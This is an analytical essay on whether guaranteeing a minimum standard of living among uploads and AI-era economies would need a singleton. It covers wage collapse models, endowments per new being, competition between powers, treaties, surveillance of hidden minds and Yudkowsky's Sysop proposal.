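A singleton would have little to pay if everyone could earn a decent living, but uploads might not be able to. Hanson illustrates why with a contract lawyer who lets others copy her as long as the copies would find life worth living. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he expects that once a thousand humans have become uploads that compete for jobs, and engineers have found a thousand useful ways to adjust their minds, almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware and utilities an upload needs.

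Suppose it costs $1,000 a year to run an upload and a job pays $5,000. An investor who makes another copy to do that job can earn up to $4,000 a year after running costs, so investors keep making copies. Each copy lowers the wage a little, and investors stop only when the wage is too close to $1,000 for another copy to be worth making.

Hanson's prediction holds only if nobody restricts copying and there are too many willing uploads for them to conspire to keep wages high. He accepts that strong global coordination could prevent these low wages, but he thinks the degree of surveillance it would need is hard to manage. In 1994 he allowed that values could also stop wages from falling, if almost no capable upload thought a copy was worth making at the going wage, but he expected selection to remove this obstacle.

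Wages could stay above what an upload needs to survive. Hanson expects uploads that copy themselves recklessly to lose out in the long run to those that invest wherever the return is highest, including in new skills and in leisure. Competition would therefore leave uploads with any comfort that improves their work enough to cover its cost, but a guaranteed minimum standard of living would have to provide any other comforts.

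Human wages could fall too. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Barnett, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He uses a standard model of the economy, in which output depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, capital *K* and land *W*:

*Y* = *A* × *L*<sup>*a*</sup> × *K*<sup>*b*</sup> × *W*<sup>*c*</sup>, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1 and all three exponents positive

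In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour. This is *a* × *Y*/*L*, so wages fall whenever labour grows faster than output.

Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, and AGI multiplies the supply of labour by a thousand. If nothing else changes, wages fall to about 6% of their old level. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only half, because land is then the only input in short supply. Doubling *A* would then return them to their old level.

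Barnett thinks that capital could be the bottleneck at first, since the world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge task. He also thinks it plausible that better technology will keep wages up for many years, but he doesn't expect technology to improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more workers pushes wages down again.

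When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and the resulting labor shortage raises wages. Machines that can do every job remove this limit, so wages can fall to what a machine costs to run, which may be too little to feed a human. Barnett guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The model doesn't produce these figures.

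His argument fails if machines can't fully replace humans. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes an earlier stage in which machines do only a few jobs and make human workers more productive, so wages rise. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, thinks machines will always complement human labour in this way. He expects people who work well with machines to become extremely wealthy and to employ others as something like personal servants. This could happen if the rich still prefer human company, but it would not help digital minds.

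Economists also point to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but replies that it shows only that humans gain something from trade, which could be too little to buy food.

Hanson and Barnett both assume that the number of workers can keep growing, so a limit on births would also help support wages. Neither treats low wages as proof that humans will be poor. Barnett notes that people could live on dividends, government support or charity. Hanson expects total wealth to rise, and thinks humans who owned a broad mix of assets could stop working and still grow richer.

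### An endowment for every new being

If beings can't rely on wages, each new one could start with enough capital to live on. *Superintelligence 17* reports that a population need not grow to the limit of its resources if parents provide for their offspring with their own money. This can be made into an exact rule.

Suppose a new upload receives capital *K*, which earns a real return of *r* a year, and the minimum standard of living costs *w* a year. After one year the upload has *K* + *rK* − *w*. Its capital never shrinks as long as *rK* ≥ *w*, so the smallest starting capital that will support it indefinitely is *w*/*r*.

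If the floor is $12,000 a year and the return is 4%, each new being needs $300,000 in capital. With $200,000, it would earn $8,000 a year, draw the rest from its capital, and run out after 28 years.

The rule limits births without a quota. The world's capital can fully endow only as many beings as its yearly return can keep at the floor, which is the limit *R*/*w* again. Anyone who wants a child or a copy has to save up its endowment first, so the population grows no faster than the capital available to support it. A drawback is that the rich can have many offspring while the poor may have none.

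A cautious singleton would ignore wages when it sets the endowment. Hanson's lawyer might agree to a copy that starts out owing money for its own brain and body, because she expects it to earn enough to repay the loan. That may be sensible for one copy, but if a million uploads make the same calculation, their copies drive down the wage they were all counting on.

It would also need a margin for falling returns. If *r* drops from 4% to 2%, an endowment of $300,000 provides only half the floor.

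Beings who already exist without enough capital would need help from taxes. Hanson suggested in 1994 that politicians should tax uploads and copies and give the money to those who would otherwise lose out. He admitted in a footnote that this would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately. Requiring whoever makes a copy to endow it avoids this problem, because the money goes to the new copy.

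### When the energy runs out

The smallest endowment, *w*/*r*, grows without limit as *r* falls towards zero. At a return of 0.1%, a floor of $12,000 a year requires $12 million per being. With no return, $300,000 pays for that floor for 25 years, and no finite sum pays for it forever.

Returns could well fall this low once technology has stopped improving and every star within reach has an owner. The singleton could then give each being a share of a star's output, such as 100 watts for as long as the star shines. This needs no economic growth, but stars burn out, leaving a fixed stock of energy.

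If the stock of energy is *E*, and *N* beings each live for *L* years and use *w* of it a year, then *N* × *L* × *w* can't exceed *E*. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, and its total output could support 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> beings at 100 watts each for that long. If somebody could store the energy without loss, it could instead support ten billion beings for about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> years, but neither group could live forever at 100 watts each.

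In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way round this, in which beings use less and less energy but never stop thinking. As Freese and Kinney explain in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, a being's rate of thought is proportional to its temperature, while its energy use is proportional to the square of its temperature, so a colder being thinks more slowly but gets more thought from each unit of energy.

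Suppose a being's temperature falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time. Its thoughts then add up roughly like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, while its energy use adds up like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. The being could therefore have infinitely many thoughts on a finite amount of energy.

A very cold being can't radiate its waste heat away fast enough. Dyson's solution was for beings to hibernate, thinking in short bursts and continuing to cool in between. By his estimate, a society as complex as present-day humanity could last forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a few hours. A singleton in such a world could keep a promise of unlimited subjective life, but not one of 100 watts.

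Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argue that the plan can't work. A hibernating being needs an alarm clock, and clocks use energy and eventually break. A being with limited memory must also erase old memories to make room for new ones, which uses energy too. They conclude that any civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy and have only a finite, though possibly enormous, amount of conscious experience. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* agrees with them and calls an eternal civilisation impossible even in principle.

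Freese and Kinney think the answer depends on what is accelerating the expansion of the universe. If it is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that never thins out, space has a minimum temperature and life must end. If the energy weakens with time, space may keep cooling fast enough for Dyson's plan to work. Physicists haven't settled which is correct.

Even in the more hopeful case, Freese and Kinney conclude that each individual is mortal, because a finite system can store only a finite number of memories. A singleton could still promise every being a fixed number of subjective years at the minimum standard of living if it set aside the energy for those years before allowing the being to exist.

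## Whether the minimum needs a single controlling agent

An independent state could limit births and demand an endowment for every new being, just as a singleton could. The case for a singleton is that such a state would eventually lose out to rivals that spend nothing on their poor. Bostrom made this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution*, where he also worried that competition might eliminate everything that makes life worth having, including consciousness.

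### Two futures without a floor

Bostrom describes two futures in which technology keeps advancing and society keeps growing more complex, but almost everything of value disappears.

In the first, uploads hire out more and more of their own thinking. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to write its letters and an executive module to run its life. More efficient competitors drive out uploads that insist on thinking for themselves. Modules that follow a common standard work better together, so the economy fills up with specialised parts instead of whole minds. These parts and the systems they form may not be conscious, in which case the economy could be rich and clever without anyone in it to benefit.

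This world would technically meet a guaranteed minimum because nobody would fall below it, so a rule about income can't prevent this outcome. The singleton would also have to ensure that beings who can benefit from an income continue to exist.

In the second future, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humans enjoy humour, love, games, music and friendship for their own sake. These tastes helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will stay useful. The most competitive life might consist of endless drudgery, aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. An upload could receive all the energy and computing power that a floor guarantees and still live like this, so a decent floor would have to include free time.

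Bostrom doubts that fun would survive as a way of showing off ability, as a peacock's tail shows off health. Uploads reproduce by copying, so they don't need to attract mates, and an auditor who can inspect a mind directly could certify its abilities using fewer resources than any display. Some displays are also worthless in themselves. At Kwakiutl potlatches in the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

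Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence in either future. Modules from different minds might never work well together, and minds of roughly human size may turn out to be the most efficient. But if competition does replace whole minds with modules, he claims that only a singleton could stop it.

### Taxes and subsidies

Bostrom calls a being a eudaemonic agent if it keeps consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake, even when this makes it less competitive. He considers two ways to protect such agents.

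One way to protect a minimum standard of living is to prevent more ruthless competitors from arising. Error-checking could stop accidental changes when minds copy themselves, but minds also change when they learn, gain new abilities or combine modules. A society that prevented all of these changes could not develop. Some people alive today would gladly give up their leisure and make many copies of themselves, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear.

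Bostrom prefers financial incentives to a ban on outsourcing, which would be crude because outsourcing is the best way to do many tasks. A tax on outsourcing, combined with a subsidy for eudaemonic minds, would leave outsourcing in place wherever it brings the greatest returns.

For example, suppose a country has two groups of uploads with equal wealth. The workaholics' wealth grows by 3% a year and the eudaemonic agents' by 2.5%. If the government takes 0.25% of the workaholics' wealth each year and gives it to the eudaemonic agents, both groups' wealth grows by 2.75% and stays equal.

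Bostrom gives three reasons why a eudaemonic life would need a subsidy even though people who value it could spend their own money on it. Powerful competitors might rob eudaemonic agents or lobby for laws that take their wealth. Some eudaemonic agents would change their priorities or have offspring with different ones, and there may not be as many other agents becoming eudaemonic. Finally, a million people might all want eudaemonic beings to exist in the distant future, while each leaves the others to pay for it. This last problem applies directly to a guaranteed minimum, since people who want everyone to have one may still hope that somebody else will fund it.

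### Why one country's floor might not last

If a single country adopted the tax, a rival country in which all the uploads are workaholics would still grow at 3%. From an equal start, the rival would be eleven times as rich as the taxing country after 1,000 years. Bostrom concludes that selection would "reemerge at a higher level", between countries instead of within them.

1. A power that pays for a floor grows more slowly than it otherwise would, unless the floor makes its economy more productive.
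2. If there are many independent powers, at least one will choose growth over a floor.
3. In the long run, the faster-growing powers control nearly everything. The others become marginal, die out or abandon their floors.
4. A power that ends this competition among its own inhabitants therefore still faces it from other powers.
5. Only an agency without rivals escapes.
6. So only a singleton can maintain a floor indefinitely.

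The minimum might disappear long before a rival overtakes the power that pays for it. Bostrom points out that powers that expect to fall behind may cut back in advance, so competition could have effects almost immediately.

Assadi's example of the rise of agriculture may be a real case of the third premise. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he explains that farming produced more calories from the same land than hunting and gathering. Farming communities therefore grew faster and could outfight their neighbours, although early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. He admits that nobody left memoirs saying which life they preferred. The example also shows that a better standard of living does little to help a society survive if its neighbours have more soldiers.

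### Two powers over a thousand years

Suppose two powers start with equal economies. One guarantees no minimum standard of living and grows at 3% a year, while the other pays for a guaranteed minimum and grows at 2.5%. After *t* years, the first economy is (1.03/1.025)<sup>*t*</sup> times as large as the second.

| Years | Growth of the power without a floor | Growth of the power with a floor | Ratio of the two | Share of the power with a floor |
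|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 19-fold | 12-fold | 1.6 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 trillion-fold | 53 billion-fold | 130 | 0.8% |

If a power that guarantees a minimum grows only half a percentage point a year more slowly than one that doesn't, the gap between them after a century is about as wide as between many neighbouring countries today. After a thousand years, the slower power's share of their combined output is almost zero.

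But the table's inhabitants need not become poor. Their economy is 53 billion times as large as when they started, and as long as their numbers grow by less than 2.5% a year, each of them keeps getting richer. Bostrom writes that the losers of a competition may lose their resources and die out, or may survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. The table shows only the second outcome. He considers that a disaster too, because the winners use up resources that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use, but it can happen without anyone falling below the minimum standard of living.

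The inhabitants are in danger if they have to compete with the other power for something in fixed supply. Suppose the two powers divide 1,000 units of energy a year in proportion to their wealth, and the floor takes 400 units. The power that provides the floor starts with 500 units, but its share drops below 400 after 83 years. It would need secure ownership of its own energy to avoid this.

It would also have to defend itself against an enemy with 130 times its wealth. Even if it succeeded, more than 99% of the combined economy would belong to a power that guarantees no minimum. A guarantee to everyone would have to cover the beings who live under that power too.

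### Whether a floor slows growth

The example assumes that the floor reduces growth by half a percentage point. Whether it does depends on what the power would otherwise have done with the money.

If every dollar of investment raises yearly output by ten cents, a power that invests 30% of its output grows at 3%. If it pays for a floor by cutting investment to 25%, it grows at 2.5%, as in the table. If it pays by taxing yachts and palaces instead, it can keep investing 30% and growing at 3%.

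This reply helps against rivals that spend on luxuries. But a rival that consumed almost nothing and invested 60% of its output would grow at 6% and overtake both those rivals and a society that funds a floor. The selection argument applies to all spending that doesn't raise future output, so a floor is no more vulnerable to it than the luxuries of the rich.

A floor can also cover its own cost, because workers who are fed, healthy and educated produce more. Bostrom makes an exception for policies that maximise productivity. The exception is probably smaller for uploads if, as Hanson expects, competition already gives them every comfort that raises their output enough to cover its cost. A floor would then add only comforts that slow growth.

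So far, countries have been able to survive despite a good deal of inefficiency. Germany introduced compulsory health insurance for workers in 1883 and is still one of the world's richest countries. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer, apparently at some cost to their economies. He suggests that this freedom might not last, because it may depend on people being far richer than they need to be to survive, and on technology changing too quickly for any set of institutions to drive out the others before conditions change again.

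In Hear This Idea, he adds that most kinds of task probably have a best method under fixed laws of nature. Technological progress has to slow as it approaches those methods, and half a percentage point then has a thousand years to make a difference. A century and a half of welfare states is therefore decent evidence about the next few decades but little evidence about the very long run.

### Agents who are willing to wait

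The third premise implies that generous values are a permanent handicap. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that they needn't be. Anybody who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend themselves, whatever they eventually want to do with those resources. Someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy people will expand as fast as a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself, and only later use the resources to make people happy.

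Christiano concludes that selection favours patience, whether goals are selfish or unselfish. If two investors start with equal wealth and both earn 5% a year, but one spends 4% of her wealth each year and the other spends 1%, the second will be almost nineteen times as rich after a century. The result is the same whether she is saving for her own benefit or to build a hospital.

Evolution hasn't worked like this so far, which Christiano attributes to two features of living things. Animals rarely plan far ahead, so they had to evolve a direct desire for food and sex. Parents also can't reliably pass on their values. Organisations have the same problem: a foundation, for example, must hire new staff from a population that doesn't share its founder's aims. Machines that plan well and copy their goals exactly would have neither limitation.

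Assadi traces the first argument of this kind to Shulman in 2012. It applies most naturally to a race to colonise space. A probe that travels between stars must already carry an enormous library of designs and maps, so an instruction to build good lives once the race is over would add almost nothing. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would fall behind by less than four light days over ten billion light years, far less than the delays caused by dust and bad luck. In an infinite universe, even this slowdown would eventually lose the probe the race, but the expansion of space limits how far anyone can go.

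If the generous power in the table follows this strategy, dropping its floor and growing at 3% for a thousand years, it ends up with half of all wealth instead of 0.8%. It can then provide very well for its inhabitants, but everyone who lived there in the meantime will have received nothing. The strategy could save most of the value of the future, especially if most beings are born late, but it can't guarantee a minimum for all future beings.

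It also works only if the race for resources ends. A power that starts spending while its rivals are still growing will fall behind, so it has to wait until no unclaimed resources are left and it can hold on to what it has.

Such patient agents might not get that far. One commenter on Christiano's post suggested that the first machines with stable values might be too inefficient to survive against cruder designs, though they might survive as a singleton. Christiano thought a competitor that can't reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won quickly by killing everyone else. He conceded that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, but he expected humanity to handle this, with a probability between 50% and 90%.

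### Whether the poor would stand for it

Bostrom's argument is about a world where many powers compete forever, but such a world might not last if most of its inhabitants live near subsistence. In *"Evicting" brain emulations* (2008), Shulman considers what happens when uploads can't pay rent on the hardware they run on.

Imagine a server farm that runs millions of copies of Alice, an expert in one programming language. A better language appears, and an investor pays to train one upload, Bob, in it and then copies him. The Bobs outbid the Alices for the hardware. Eviction is fatal to an upload with nowhere else to run, so millions of closely related minds expect to die because their skills are out of date. Most other uploads can see that the same thing will eventually happen to them.

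Shulman doubts that the Alices would go without resisting. The power to fight depends more on numbers, ability and weapons than on who legally owns the hardware, and uploads would have the numbers and the ability. He expects them to seize the owners' capital unless somebody can reliably make them obey, by force or by controlling what they want. But anyone with that much control could use the uploads to set up a singleton.

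This is a good argument that property isn't secure where there is extreme poverty, but it doesn't show that a revolt would produce a minimum standard of living. If the Alices won and kept copying themselves, they would soon be poor again, and a singleton with an army of obedient uploads might have no interest in their welfare.

The weak point is the assumption that the Alices want to live. Shulman (2010), in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, describes pressures that favour groups of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such an Alice might accept eviction if it helped her clan, in which case a harsh social order could last a long time. Hanson doubted that early copies would be so loyal, since even twins fight.

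### Strong defences

Competition matters less if nobody can take what belongs to someone else. Assadi lists three conditions, any of which could in principle stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers.

His historical example of the third is the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from almost all the good land on the continents, but for a long time had no ships that could reach the most remote islands. The islanders didn't need an agreement with the farmers, or even to know about them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe may similarly isolate groups of galaxies from one another. Until then, it is unclear whether technology will favour defence.

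With strong enough defences, the generous power in the table could guarantee the minimum. Its enemy has 130 times its wealth, so a dollar spent on defence would have to offset more than 130 dollars spent on attack. An advantage that large may be possible. Assadi notes that nuclear weapons and artillery aimed at Seoul give North Korea far more influence than its small economy would suggest.

North Korea also shows the problem with strong defences. Its people went through a terrible famine in the 1990s, and its weapons help to keep outsiders from interfering. Strong defences protect cruel powers just as well as generous ones. They therefore allow a minimum wherever the local rulers want one, but make it harder for anyone to extend it to everyone else.

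### Shares in space

Another proposal gives individuals enough property to look after themselves. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, favours an idea that the engineer Eric Drexler called "Inheritance Day" in 1986. Humanity would choose a day and give everyone alive on that day an equal share of all unclaimed resources in space, which they could keep or sell.

Peterson and colleagues share Barnett's worry about human wages but expect capital to earn extraordinary returns. Handing out property that nobody owns yet would meet less opposition than taxing what people already have, and it would prevent a wasteful race to occupy space. They recommend holding most of each share in trust and releasing it gradually, because hardly anyone has experience managing a star.

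The shares could be huge. Peterson and colleagues quote the investor Jaan Tallinn, who calculated that a single galaxy has about fifty star systems for every living human.

Later generations would get whatever the owners chose to leave them. Drexler wanted this because it rewards the frugal and gives people no extra resources for having more offspring. But if an owner has fifty stars and the number of heirs doubles every generation, each heir in the sixth generation gets less than one star, and uploads could double six times in a week. A careless owner could also sell everything and leave descendants with nothing. Inheritance Day provides a very high minimum for humans alive on that day but no minimum for anyone else, unless the law also requires parents to endow their offspring.

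The owners also need their titles protected, particularly if Shulman is right about evictions. Peterson and colleagues distrust central power, and they propose guarding against attack with a network of automatic systems that monitor one another and act against any that break the rules. They accept that this network would have "an effective monopoly of force". If it covered everyone and upheld every claim to territory, it would be close to a singleton, even though no person or government controlled it.

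### Permanent alliances

Bostrom considers a "detour" in which no singleton exists at first and the different kinds of agent fight over resources. Ecology suggests that the less efficient kind would die out. But he thinks eudaemonic agents might do better than that because, unlike plants and animals, they can sign treaties.

The war would be fought between mixed coalitions, each looking for recruits, and not simply between eudaemonic agents and everyone else. Human alliances shift because nobody can prove that they will stay loyal, but advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently, perhaps by letting their allies scan their minds and control their motives. Some eudaemonic agents could then demand a guarantee of their way of life in exchange for joining a coalition. If their side won, its other members couldn't go back on the deal.

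A coalition's victory in war provides a minimum standard of living only for those who joined the coalition early enough and bargained well. Beings on the losing side have no claim to anything, and neither do beings born later, unless the original deal included them. The war could also destroy much of what the winners hoped to share, or kill everyone.

Bostrom adds that a permanent alliance able to enforce basic laws on all its members would be a kind of singleton. He therefore sees this route as a slow and dangerous way to create a singleton, and would prefer to create one directly.

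### Binding agreements

If every power promised to pay for a minimum standard of living and limit copying, none would fall behind the others by doing so. Assadi cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that people often solve such problems without a ruler.

In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences to avoid overfishing. They also divided the fishing area into numbered places, far enough apart not to interfere with one another. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting place and moved along by one every day, so everybody had a turn at each. The fishers did the monitoring and enforcement themselves. States have done something similar, for instance when they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

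Powers that agree to limit the copying of minds would have to inspect each other's computers closely, because a data centre that secretly runs a million extra minds may look much like one that forecasts the weather. Cheating was easier to detect in Alanya, where a fisher could easily see a boat in the wrong place.

They would also have trouble making binding commitments. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of the disputed resources, but those resources would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more later.

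One remedy is for each country to hand over a deposit, which it loses if it breaks the agreement. The deposit must be worth more than the gain from cheating. A country that secretly drops its minimum and grows at 3% a year instead of 2.5% will be 5% larger after ten years than if it had complied, and 63% larger after a century. A moderate deposit might therefore be enough if inspectors can catch cheats within a decade, but no country would be willing to hand over enough if detection took a century.

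Future machines might make promises easier to trust by showing each other their code or by jointly building robots to enforce a treaty. Assadi is cautious about this because modern AI systems may understand their own workings no better than we understand our brains. Even code that people can read may hide a trick. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest but let a country cheat. The winning program could accept an object with a very small amount of fissile material as a genuine warhead.

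Prosperity should help too, since people who are already rich have less to gain from breaking an agreement. But this depends on the rich caring less about each extra dollar, and Assadi warns that future minds might not. An upload that wants as many copies of itself as possible would value a second galaxy as much as the first. The best time to reach an agreement may be before such minds become powerful.

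Without a single controlling agent, only an agreement among powers could provide the minimum for everyone. It would have to include every power, because any power outside it could grow faster than the rest and eventually make them give up. It would also have to prevent members from leaving.

Whether it would then already be a singleton depends partly on the definition. Assadi treats world government and strong coordination as separate conditions, but admits that the boundary is fuzzy. He isn't sure, for example, whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation (1781 to 1789). Bostrom lists a stable alliance of leading powers as a possible singleton.

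Bostrom's definition gives a singleton two powers, the ability to put down threats and control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. These powers are a better test of whether an agreement is a singleton than the name is. The ozone agreement fails the test because it covers only a few chemicals. An agreement to guarantee a minimum standard of living would pass, because it would have to settle how much each member contributes, how many minds each member may create and what happens to any member that rebels.

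On that reading, guaranteeing a minimum for everyone does require a singleton. If a singleton must be an agency with a recognisable centre, Bostrom's argument doesn't show that the minimum requires one, because independent powers could enforce the same rules on one another if they could detect secret copying and bind themselves permanently.

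## How a singleton would enforce the minimum across minds, distance and time

A singleton that wanted every covered being to have at least the minimum standard of living would still have to find those beings, provide for them and stop anyone who would push them below it. It could do this on one planet through administration and policing, but across a galaxy, police would usually arrive too late, so it would depend on colonists who want to keep the law themselves.

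### Registers, licences and payments

The singleton would first need a register of every mind, with the hardware it runs on and its speed. An owner could cheat by leaving minds out, and the obvious check is to measure electricity use. Suppose a data centre draws one megawatt and has registered 8,000 minds at 100 watts each. Those minds use 800 kilowatts, and the owner claims that the other 200 are used for weather forecasts. That power could instead be running 2,000 hidden minds at the same speed. In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says that hardware costs rise in proportion to an upload's speed. If power use does too, the same 200 kilowatts could run two million minds at a thousandth of that speed. Measuring electricity use would therefore show that the owner might be hiding minds, but not how many.

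Each birth or copy would also need a licence, such as a digital signature that approved hardware checks before starting a new mind. Criminals might forge signatures or build hardware that doesn't check them, and inspectors would then find minds without valid licences. A corrupt licensing office would be harder to notice, because all the minds it approved would have valid licences. The warning sign would be a fall in resources per licensed mind.

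These rules would be hard to apply to temporary copies. Hanson told io9 that an upload that works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much hardware per hour of work as one that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen. He expects most working uploads to be such short-lived copies. If each one needed an endowment to support it forever, nobody could afford to make one for a day's work. But if temporary copies were exempt, an employer could run them back to back, 1,095 a year, and none would be entitled to the minimum.

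Hanson suggests that such copies could instead retire to a slow life of leisure. One retired copy needs little hardware, but retired copies accumulate. At a thousandth of the working speed, 1,000 of them use as much hardware as one worker, and a job staffed around the clock produces that many in eleven months. After ten years, the job's retired copies would need about eleven times as much hardware as the worker. The singleton would have to charge employers for these retirements in advance.

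Every licence would require an endowment whose returns cover the minimum. A parent might borrow the money, give it to the copy and have the copy transfer it back the next day. The singleton could detect this from the accounts, and could prevent it by holding endowments in trusts that the copies can't give away.

A payment may not help a mind even if it arrives, because the owner of the hardware could take the money or keep the mind switched off. Karnofsky points out in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that whoever controls a digital person's virtual environment could have almost unlimited control over that person. The owner could show a deprived mind a false bank balance and calendar. The singleton could give every mind a way to complain that its owner can't block, but the owner might edit the mind so that it never wants to complain. The singleton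 would therefore have good reason to inspect a data centre where a million minds never complained about anything.

### Hanson's warning about slavery

Hanson argues that high pay makes hidden minds more likely. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines that an upload costs $10 a year to run but market wages are $100. Anyone who secretly copies an upload and makes it work for nothing gains $90 a year. He warns that owners might copy ordinary uploads onto secret computers against their will and torture them into working.

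His historical comparison comes from the economist Paul Krugman. A landowner gains little by enslaving a worker whose free wage would barely cover food and housing, and Krugman says that serfdom had withered away by 1300, when Europe was Malthusian. Russian serfdom arose mainly in the 16th century. Gunpowder had made the steppe nomads less dangerous and opened the rich lands of Ukraine to settlement, so land was plentiful and workers were scarce. Free peasants could have bargained for more, so the ruling class tied them to the land.

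Hanson concludes that letting wages fall to near subsistence would be far more robust than searching for hidden slaves. His argument applies even to a minimum funded by endowments, because a limit on copying makes workers scarce, which raises wages.

Many English peasants were still unfree when plague arrived in 1348 and killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population. Workers became scarce across Europe, yet serfdom declined in England and grew harsher in much of eastern Europe. Scarcity gave landowners a motive to stop workers from leaving, but whether they could do so depended largely on who held power. In Russia, the state helped them recapture runaways. A singleton that wanted to guarantee a minimum standard of living would instead side with uploaded minds against anyone trying to hold them in similar conditions.

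Low wages also remove only the commercial motive for slavery. Hanson told io9 that criminals might steal a copy of a mind to torture secrets out of it, and those secrets would be just as valuable if wages were low. His remedy would also leave free uploads with little more than a slave would get. The commercial motive could disappear without low wages if software with no feelings could do the same work for the same $10.

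Fines could deter slavery only if inspectors caught enough of it. If an owner gained $90 a year from each hidden mind, with a 1% chance of detection each year, the fine would have to exceed $9,000 per mind, or 90 years of an honest upload's wages. An owner with a million hidden minds would owe $9 billion after gaining $90 million a year, and probably couldn't pay. Hanson told io9 that minimum wages for uploads might need draconian enforcement. He also worried that places with minimum wages would lose out to places without them. A singleton wouldn't face that competition, but owners could still evade its rules.

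### How closely a singleton would have to watch

Hanson thinks it might be very hard to find hidden slaves without continually inspecting every physical object that might house a computer. Whether a singleton would have to inspect that much depends on what it has promised.

To keep the population within its resources, the singleton would only have to find large groups of hidden minds, because a few couldn't use up a civilisation's energy. Computers turn the energy they use into heat, so a million minds at 100 watts each would give off 100 megawatts, as much as a large data centre. At a tenth of a watt each, they would still give off 100 kilowatts, roughly what eighty American homes use. The singleton could monitor power supplies and chip factories and leave private life alone.

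Guaranteeing the minimum to every single being is much harder. A mind running on a tenth of a watt could be suffering inside a toy, and no power meter would reveal it. Encryption would make such minds even harder to find. Programmers can already process encrypted data without decrypting it, though far more slowly than usual, and somebody might one day run a mind this way on a server without the owner's knowledge. The singleton would have to ban large encrypted computations or hold the keys to all of them.

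Surveillance can itself lower the standard of living. Constant inspection puts nobody below a minimum that guarantees only survival, but it could put everybody below one that guarantees a good life, if a good life includes privacy. An automatic inspector that reports only hidden minds would be less intrusive than human police, although a new ruler could tell it to look for dissidents too.

Rescuing hidden minds could be very expensive. If inspectors free a million of them, each is entitled to the floor. With an endowment of $300,000 each, as in the earlier example, this would cost $300 billion, which the criminal is unlikely to have. Someone might also create minds just to force the singleton to support them. The singleton would need a reserve for such cases, and could run the rescued minds slowly until it had the money. If rescues kept costing more than the fines and the reserve could cover,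 the floor would eventually fall for everyone.

### The Sysop Scenario

A singleton could make unlicensed minds impossible to run instead of searching for them. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes an early design for this, in which a superintelligent machine would become the "Sysop", short for system operator. The Sysop would act as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system and later in all of human space.

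Yudkowsky explained why he favoured this by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are uploads who live peacefully in independent communities called polises. He doubted that this peace could last. If every new superintelligence set up its own polis, one would eventually be an aggressor and swallow everyone who wasn't already behind strong defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new superintelligence had a 5% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one would pass 50% with the 14th and 99% with the 90th.

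Perfect defences would lead to what he considered an even worse problem, the "hell polis", whose rulers could torture trillions of victims while nobody outside could stop them.

Under a Sysop, communities could still have their own virtual rules, but the underlying system would step in if anybody tried to create and abuse a sentient being. Someone who hated interference could do anything they liked with the matter they controlled, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, the system would block the attempt with an "illegal operation" error.

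Yudkowsky also warned that, without a rule to govern copying, humanity might clone itself into abject poverty within three subjective seconds. He suggested dividing the solar system among the six billion people then alive and requiring anyone who created a new citizen to endow it with a "Minimum Living Space". This might be enough computing power to run at full speed and form new memories until the end of the universe, or at least until mining probes returned from Alpha Centauri.

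The Sysop would have to tell whether any program somebody tried to run contained a mind. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof which implies that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. The Sysop could get round this by watching programs as they run, or by allowing only those it can check in advance. But it would also need a reliable test for consciousness, and nobody has one.

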